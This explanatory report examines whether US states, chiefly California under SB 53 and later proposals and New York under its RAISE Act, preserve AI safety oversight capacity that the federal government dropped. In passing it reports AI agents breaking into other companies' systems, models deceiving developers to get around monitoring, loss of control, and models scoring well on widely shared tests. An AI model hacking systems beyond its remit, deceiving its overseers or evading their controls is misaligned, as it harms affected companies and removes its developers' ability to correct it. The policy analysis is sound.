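# US state governments as a refuge for AI safety policy capacity

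## What is AI safety policy capacity, and what did the federal government give up?

AI safety policy capacity is a government's ability to oversee powerful AI systems. It requires laws, people who understand the technology, information about what companies are building, money, testing tools, and developers who will talk to officials. In the United States, most of what capacity existed belonged to the federal government until January 2025. The second Trump administration then gave up binding AI safety rules and some of the staff and programmes that supported them.

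Several states have passed their own rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

The states would be a refuge if they preserved the powers and expertise that the federal government gave up until it wanted them back. How well this idea fits depends partly on how much capacity the federal government had in the first place.

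### The five parts of capacity

Capacity has five parts, and a government can be strong in one and weak in another.

- Legal authority is the power to require something of a company. Under SB 53, for example, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident (the statute defines which events count) to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, Cal OES.
- Staff means people who can read a technical report and tell whether it is any good. They can be slow to arrive. The US Tech Force, a federal hiring programme that began in December 2025, had taken on only 10 employees by the following June, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).
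- Information is what officials know about particular models and about what goes wrong with them. One way to get it is early access. A federal order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government their most powerful models 30 days before release, as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) explains.
- Money and tools pay for and make possible the government's own checks. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed in partnership with a federal testing office.
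- Working relations with developers are the contacts and agreements through which officials get to see a model at all. In 2026 the same federal office signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as covering tests both before and after release.

DualChem illustrates why a government would want its own tools. It asks about chemistry that could be used for good or bad purposes, such as how to synthesise a given material. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that when Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, the models often answered even after recognising that a question might be dangerous. Scale's policy chief also told FedScoop that models learn to do well on widely distributed tests, so the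 questions have to be kept from them. A government that relies on public benchmarks may therefore get results that make models look better than they are.

The parts of policy capacity depend on one another. A reporting duty does little if nobody who receives the report can interpret it, and a good test doesn't help if the developer won't share the model. The parts also take different amounts of time to build and to lose. A president can cancel a reporting duty by signing an order, but a testing team takes years to build and can gradually lose its staff without anyone deciding to close it.

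### What Washington had before January 2025

The main federal effort was *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and President Joe Biden issued this one in the autumn of 2023. Its enforceable provision for frontier developers required them to tell the Commerce Department about very large training runs, defined as those above 10^26 operations, and to hand over the results of their safety tests. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry. California and New York later wrote the same 10^26 threshold into their laws.

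Alongside the order, the Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory for measurement and technical standards. The EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unsigned wiki, dates the announcement to the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. It lists an initial budget of $10 million in March 2024 and a consortium of more than 280 member organisations by the end of that year.

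The institute could not compel anyone to act. Its staff drafted guidelines and tested models that companies chose to share. NIST's list of work from this period includes a pre-release evaluation that the institute conducted with its British counterpart.

Even at its height, federal capacity consisted of roughly one binding duty on frontier developers and one small office that depended on voluntary cooperation. Neither rested on a statute that Congress had written for overseeing frontier models. A president had set them up by order, so the next president could end them the same way.

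### What the Trump administration withdrew

President Donald Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, when the reporting duty was less than fifteen months old. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which revoked existing AI policies "that act as barriers to American AI innovation" and made it national policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance", as quoted by CounselStack. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, which the White House published in July 2025.

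In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Its announcement, which ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The work shifted with the name. In a presentation of March 2026, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas:

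- spreading AI through the US economy;
- shaping the international environment in favour of American AI;
- tracking competition with China;
- supporting secure deployment;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

Somebody who cared mainly about whether American developers keep their own models under control would find little in that list.

The federal retreat is hardest to see in CAISI's funding. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report of November 2026, puts the office's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If the wiki's figure for 2024 is right, the office has as much money as it began with. It has been poorly funded throughout, while the models it is supposed to test have become far more capable.

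The staff losses are clearer, though hard to count. The Associated Press reported departures from CAISI without giving a number, and NIST also lost staff in the administration's 2025 workforce cuts. The Commerce Department hired a CAISI director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

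The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why reports on the safety of certain AI systems were no longer coming out. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office's web page under its newest name, still shows an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The centre therefore seems to have kept publishing research until around the summer, and it has continued to issue guidance since. The change still matters to the states, because officials in Sacramento or Albany can't use an evaluation that stays inside the Commerce Department unless someone passes it on privately.

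### What remains

The federal government still evaluates AI models. CAISI still has its testing agreements, and NIST describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. Its evaluations focus on what NIST calls "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In July 2026, NIST also launched an evaluation platform that grades models on data reserved for that purpose (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

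In October, CAISI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance closer to the old safety agenda. It sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of models in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) act without instruction and get around their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government.

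The same is true of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It tells agencies to build a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks, and to use it to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may let the government examine those models before release. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), published in the conservative Daily Signal, notes that the order imposes no licensing or pre-clearance. Mitchell adds that Trump had put off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology figures. The administration finished the testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, so outsiders could not check what developers had agreed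 to.

One public product of the June order is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House launched in July. It uses AI models to find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes, according to a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Gold Eagle protects software that AI might attack but places no obligations on AI developers.

The most visible federal step was the White House accord, which Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the six companies agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems do what the designers intended, and to keep their tools from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.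 Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law.

Officials followed up by meeting the accord's signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) on 3 December and setting deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them, citing a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will put internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review compliance. Neither date has arrived, so nobody can say whether the accord has changed what the companies do. In November the Associated Press noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor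 them.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and an order of 29 September required agencies to adopt it, so CAISI became CAISSI. The Force's other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

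The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the Force used its first meeting to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". It discussed no new laws or rules. Yet its leaders had told AI companies that same week that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents, and one of those leaders, the Pentagon official Emil Michael, is to build a reporting system for the labs. The administration is thus using pressure to try to recover some of the information it stopped requiring in January 2025.

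Some of this activity may weaken CAISI, the one office with testing experience. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings will be softened to suit the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and executive discretion. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since the centre could gain funds and influence while the public and the states learn less from it.

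### The administration's reasons

Officials have given several reasons for opposing binding rules. Order 14179 rests on the claim that earlier policies hindered innovation. Clayton emphasizes competition between countries. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). At the signing of the accord, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

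The competition argument is the most serious of these, but it doesn't apply equally to every rule. A licence that delays a release could make a developer lose its lead, whereas reporting an incident afterwards takes very little time, and the Force's own leaders evidently want such reports. The argument does explain why the administration objects to state rules as well as federal ones, since either could slow a developer just as much.

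The Justice Department has also taken up the objection, and in November 2026 it announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that one of the task force's jobs is to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

### Why states can regulate AI companies, and how Congress can stop them

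The US Constitution gives the federal government a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states. A state therefore needs no permission from Washington to regulate business within its borders, and states have long supervised insurers, licensed doctors and policed consumer fraud. A state can also apply its rules to out-of-state companies that do business there. But courts can strike down a state law that discriminates against interstate commerce or burdens it too heavily.

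The larger limit is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so federal law prevails when the two conflict. Congress can expressly preempt state law in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption, for example when a company could not obey both laws at once or when Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left no room for the states.

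How much state law a federal statute displaces depends on whether Congress writes a floor or a ceiling. A floor sets a minimum and allows stricter state rules. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require employers to pay more. A ceiling overrides stricter state rules. Suppose Congress gave AI developers ten days to report a serious incident and a state gave them three. A developer in that state would still have three days if the federal rule were a floor, but ten if it were a ceiling.

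A voluntary accord is not law, so it does not override state law. The federal retreat therefore had the side effect of helping the states, because without binding federal rules on frontier models, state laws had little to conflict with. The administration has since tried to close that gap with Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, and members of Congress have introduced preemption bills.

### What a refuge would have to do

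To count as a refuge for this capacity, the states would have to preserve it, and what that involves differs for each of the five parts. Staff can move from a federal office to a state one and take their know-how with them, but federal legal authority can't move, so a state that wants a reporting duty has to pass its own law. A state may therefore build a good deal of capacity, including new offices, without preserving any that the federal government gave up.

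The states would also have to make the capacity useful in the meantime. An office that only files the incident reports it receives preserves some capacity, but it does not oversee anyone. A state would show that it was using the capacity if it asked a developer a hard question because of a report, or if a developer changed a practice because a state official was watching.

Finally, the capacity would have to be available to the federal government again. Federal officials would need to hire the people, see the information and take over the methods, and someone has to arrange for this in advance. A state office could do excellent work for years and still fail to meet this condition if confidentiality rules kept its incident reports from federal agencies or if its staff had no route into federal jobs.

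## What powers and information has California given itself?

SB 53 lets California require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, to report serious incidents to the state and to follow their own safety plans. The state can sue the largest developers if they don't comply. But the law doesn't let officials demand a model for testing or stop a company from releasing one. Legislators considered stronger powers in 2024 and 2025 but left them out. In November 2026 a state report proposed bringing several of them back.

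### From the SB 1047 veto to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener made the first attempt with SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly and completely, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. It would also have required a board to approve the state's regulations before they took effect, according to a summary on LegiPlex, a legislative database. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

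That day, Newsom also brought in outside experts, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, and signed SB 896 (Governor of California, 2024). The law requires Cal OES to expand its study of how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including through attacks that cause mass casualties. Cal OES was already working with frontier AI companies on risks to energy infrastructure, so it had at least some contact with the industry when legislators later needed an office to receive incident reports.

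The experts published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that June, while Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws. They endorsed no bill, as CDO Magazine noted, but they recommended tracking the risks that appear after a model's release. They also concluded that the industry needed independent outside evaluation, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They expected the federal government to act eventually, and wrote that good state policies could "maintain critical pathways for federal action", as quoted by GovTech.

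SB 53 follows an approach called "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies check the claims. Legislators can then use what they learn to decide whether stricter rules make sense.

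Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. The law relies more on trust than on verification. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor any material reasonably needed for the audit, and send the results to the Attorney General. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis of a later bill, describes that draft. Legislators removed the audit requirement, and the final law contains neither SB 1047's shutdown requirement nor its board.

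Lawmakers also made smaller cuts. A July 2025 draft would have protected contractors who reported dangers and let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer. The final law protects only certain employees, and the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, starting by 1 January 2027. The law kept SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster.

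### Which companies and dangers SB 53 covers

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The threshold of 10^26 operations that defines a frontier model counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Legislators wrote in the act that they wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but that those companies' models might become dangerous later and require another law.

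Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
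- acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, and falls in the value of a company's shares. The damage threshold is high. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and did $300 million of damage to a group of banks, that would be less than a third of the threshold.

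### What developers have to publish and report

| Duty | Who has it | Who receives the information | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public | By the time of release |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Cal OES, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
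| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Cal OES | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Warning of imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | The police or another suitable public safety authority | Within 24 hours |

A company's safety framework must explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous and what it does then. It must also cover the company's use of outside evaluators, its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its response to incidents. The company picks its own danger thresholds, and no state official approves them. But it must follow the framework it publishes, so precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. The main safeguard against a company weakening its framework is publicity, since a company that makes a material change must publish the new version with a justification.

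The transparency report accompanies each new or substantially modified frontier model. In it, any frontier developer must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can black out trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

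SB 53 replaces only part of the reporting duty in President Biden's order, which Trump cancelled in January 2025. The closest equivalent is the public report that SB 53 requires, but this gives California only summaries of test results, when the public gets them, and no notice that a training run has begun. California also receives information about incidents and internal use, which Biden's reporting duty didn't cover in the same way.

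Developers can use a model inside the company before they offer it to anyone else, so a transparency report comes too late to help with internal use. Cal OES gets the summaries instead, and may show them only to staff with a specific need to know.

Critical safety incidents are narrower than the name suggests. SB 53 lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
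- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke it and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only deception can be a reportable incident before anyone has come to harm. If an agent breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone, roughly as OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026, the incident may not be reportable. That depends on whether the agent also deceived its own developer and how much the episode raised the risk, and the developer is the first to judge both. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

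Cal OES must review incident reports from developers and may review reports from the public. It can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, and it may accept an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will have to rely mostly on an annual report with anonymised totals, which Cal OES must send to the governor and legislature from 1 January 2027.

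### Penalties and whistleblowers

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. A large developer risks up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A statement made reasonably and in good faith is not a violation. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause refers only to large ones.

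SB 53 provides for no inspectors, so the state depends heavily on people inside the companies to learn whether a developer's reports are true. The act protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not silence or punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

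An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a hard standard to meet, that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. The Attorney General will not publish individual cases but must give the legislature and governor anonymised totals each year from 2027.

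### CalCompute

CalCompute is a plan for a computing cluster that the state or its public university would run, so that researchers without a large company's money could use powerful hardware. SB 53 only sets up a consortium to work out how to build it. The consortium sits in the Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's internal administration, and has 14 unpaid members from universities, national laboratories, labour organisations, public interest groups and the technology field.

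By 1 January 2027 the agency must send the legislature the consortium's report. It has to cover:

- the public, private and non-profit computing infrastructure that California already has;
- the cost of building and maintaining the cluster, and where the money might come from;
- how the cluster should be governed and which users and projects it should support;
- the state's technology workforce, and any planned partnerships with companies.

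The consortium dissolves after it reports. These provisions take effect only if the legislature appropriates money for them. The version in SB 1047 set the deadline a year earlier. As of August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, showed no filing.

A public cluster could help California with tools, one of its weaker areas, because state or university staff could use it to run tests that need a lot of computing power. But SB 53 describes the cluster's purpose broadly, as research and innovation that benefit the public and wider access to computing, and reserves none of it for checking frontier models.

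### SB 813 and AB 1405

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about who may check AI systems. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a state seal of approval for independent verification organizations, which are auditors that the state has recognised as expert in assessing the risks of AI.

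The text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows how the Government Operations Agency would approve auditors. The agency first publishes its requirements. An auditor then applies, describing its qualifications and its proposed tests and methods. The agency considers whether the applicant has enough technical staff, can manage conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay for their assessments at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency also needs procedures for suspending or removing an auditor that, for example, misrepresents its work or has lapses in cybersecurity.

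SB 813 expressly allows developers to release a model without hiring a verifier. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

The argument for passing a voluntary scheme first was that California had repeatedly tried to require audits without specifying who was qualified to do them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection identified several bills that had lost their audit requirements in the legislature. The California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups had opposed AB 1405 partly because, they said, AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked agreed procedures and professional discipline. The committee's staff saw the lack of a framework as a reason to create one.

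Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, sponsored SB 813. The Omidyar Network, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, supported it. TechNet, a trade association, opposed the version before the committee in July 2026, warning that developers could face incompatible standards in different states. The Senate approved the final text by 37 votes to none.

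A system of private verifiers could leave the state with little expertise of its own, though legislators at one point planned to build some. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the bill's successive drafts. At first, the Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify models. If someone sued a developer over an injury, certification would have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Later drafts replaced this with a state AI Standards and Safety Commission. In one of them, the commission would have provided technical expertise and charged verifiers fees to cover its costs. The final law omits the commission, the fees and the presumption.

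The Chamber of Commerce had objected that no seven commissioners could know enough to judge safety standards for medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. Committee staff suggested giving the commission more staff or adding specialist working groups. Legislators dropped the commission and kept the working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups give the agency expertise while it writes its criteria, but they don't give it permanent staff who could spot a weak test three years later.

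The Alliance for Secure AI argued that the state should set standards and independent experts should apply them, because technical requirements written into a statute may be out of date before they take effect. Private organisations can probably also hire specialists whom a government salary wouldn't attract. This is a reasonable argument, but the Alliance was defending the draft that included a standing commission. The agency still has to tell good verifiers from bad ones, and the law as passed leaves out the commission that was supposed to help it do so.

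The verifiers' annual reports to the state must summarise their standards and methods and describe changes in their governance and funding, but they don't have to include what the verifiers found in any particular model. SB 813 could therefore produce a healthy auditing profession while officials learn almost nothing new about the models.

### The September 2026 executive order

Governor Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) nine days after signing SB 813. It cites AI agents that had hacked other companies and apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons. The order speeds up work on both new laws. The Government Operations Agency must publish its application requirements and criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027, eight months ahead of the statutory deadline. It must finish the preparatory work for the auditor registry by 1 December 2027.

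Newsom also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to consult national experts and Cal OES and report on whether four changes to state law would be technically feasible and effective:

- making all large frontier developers host verification organizations in their labs for periodic audits and evaluations;
- having independent verifiers check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file;
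- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with a verifier checking regularly that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover more losses of control, including those that large developers had recently reported.

The order reopened the question of a shutdown requirement, two years after Newsom vetoed the bill that contained one, but it didn't itself require any company to install a kill switch.

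### The November recommendations

The agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November, according to an Anadolu Agency story in UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom presented the report two days later. Four outside experts advised on it, including a former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

The proposals would change most of the arrangements in SB 53:

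| Subject | Law in December 2026 | Proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety standards | Large developers write their own frameworks | The state sets baseline standards |
| Independent testing | Voluntary | Mandatory during training, development and deployment |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 48 hours, covering more incidents |
| Emergency shutdown | No such state power in SB 53 | State officials can order one |
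| Whistleblowers | Certain current employees | Contractors and former employees too |
| AI that develops AI | Covered only through general duties on internal use | Disclosure of the computing power involved, and a power to cap the practice |

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the baseline standards as rules for all AI companies, but Anadolu reports that they apply only to major developers of advanced models. The difference would matter a great deal to smaller companies, and legislators would have to settle it in a bill.

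To order a shutdown, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control of a model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order when the danger passed. Cal OES would then investigate and update its safety guidance. CalMatters reports that the power is meant for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system, and that developers of large systems would have to show beforehand that they can switch them off.

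This would be a much stronger power than any the federal government had under Biden's order. It would also demand more of the state's staff, who might have only hours to decide whether the evidence was good enough. It would work poorly for a model whose weights the developer had already published, because the developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers.

The proposed limits on AI development respond to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The governor's office warned that unchecked progress toward this could leave people unable to see or control how AI develops. The limits would apply to a company's research before it had a product to release, going well beyond SB 53, which mostly requires companies to explain and report what they do.

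The report also addresses auditors' independence. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs because the auditors want to keep working with them. The agency recommended that the state have the power to license verifiers and revoke their licences. It also suggested that officials might assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose who examines them. Verifiers would have to give regulators their unredacted findings, which would close the gap that SB 813 left. A surcharge on the fees companies pay to auditors would help fund CalCompute.

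None of this binds anyone until the legislature passes it. Legislators can introduce bills starting 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority when he takes office in January. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation.

Newsom urged Trump and Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum rather than a maximum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But SB 53 bars California's own cities and counties from adding rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won't be in Sacramento to revise it because he has won a seat in Congress, where he has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation.

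## What has New York built to apply its RAISE Act?

The RAISE Act requires almost the same safety documents from developers as California's SB 53, and differs mainly in who handles them. New York has created a permanent office, DIGIT, that can write rules and charge developers for its costs. The Attorney General has set up a separate unit to enforce the law, and a new research centre at a public university will test AI systems. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so these bodies have not yet handled an incident under it.

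### From the June 2025 bill to the March 2026 law

The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats from New York City. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, about a week after Trump issued Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws, but only on the condition that legislators would rewrite it. New York governors often sign bills this way, and the legislature then passes the agreed changes in a "chapter amendment". Lawmakers introduced the RAISE Act's amendment on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

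The amendment to the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed and replaced the whole article of law that the original act had created. This was much more than the "certain clarifications" described in Hochul's signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes.

The biggest loss from the first version was its testing requirement. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a large developer would have had to test each frontier model before releasing it in New York to determine whether it created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The first version didn't define "unreasonable", so companies would have had to guess what it meant, and courts would have had wide discretion to interpret it.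 The final law lets developers set the danger thresholds, as SB 53 does.

The amendment also changed which companies the law covers. The first version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. The final version uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. A company that spends heavily on training but earns little now avoids the heaviest duties, and a distilled model below the computing threshold falls outside the law. The final version is stricter in one respect, because its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

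Maximum penalties also fell. The cap for a first violation dropped from $10 million in the first version to $1 million in the final law, Mondaq reports. The first version also had a broader list of reportable incidents, which included unauthorised use of a frontier model, according to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker.

In exchange, the state got an office to administer the law. In EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Hochul presented the result as a "unified benchmark" with California, while Bores said it went beyond SB 53 "in significant ways". Hochul's description fits what companies must disclose, and Bores's fits how the state will administer the law.

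### What developers must do from January 2027

The act covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, so a developer based in San Francisco isn't exempt. It exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides researchers with computing power, and academic research at accredited New York universities. The act requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California's SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company that already publishes them for California can probably use the same text.

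New York's registration requirement has no equivalent in California. A large frontier developer can't legally develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with DIGIT and paid its share of the costs. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its main owners. A private company has to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years, whereas a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50% or more. Companies renew the statement at least every two years, and DIGIT publishes a list of those that have filed.

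Unlike a licence, registration doesn't require a developer to show that its models are safe. After a hearing, DIGIT can fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day. That comes to $365,000 over a year, less than 0.1% of the annual revenue a company needs to count as large. DIGIT can also collect any unpaid fees, so a company wouldn't save money by not registering. According to Wiley's summary, the Attorney General can also sue over a missing disclosure statement, with much higher penalties.

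A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger stops a company from delaying its report by keeping an internal investigation open. Suppose engineers find logs on Monday morning showing that a model deceived them to switch off its monitoring, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The company would have until Thursday morning to report the incident, even if it was still working out why the model did it.

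The first report can be brief. The developer gives the date, explains why the event qualifies, describes it in a short and plain statement, and states whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can send more later. Like California, New York also requires developers to warn of imminent danger within 24 hours.

New York copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the shorter deadline may not apply when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone.

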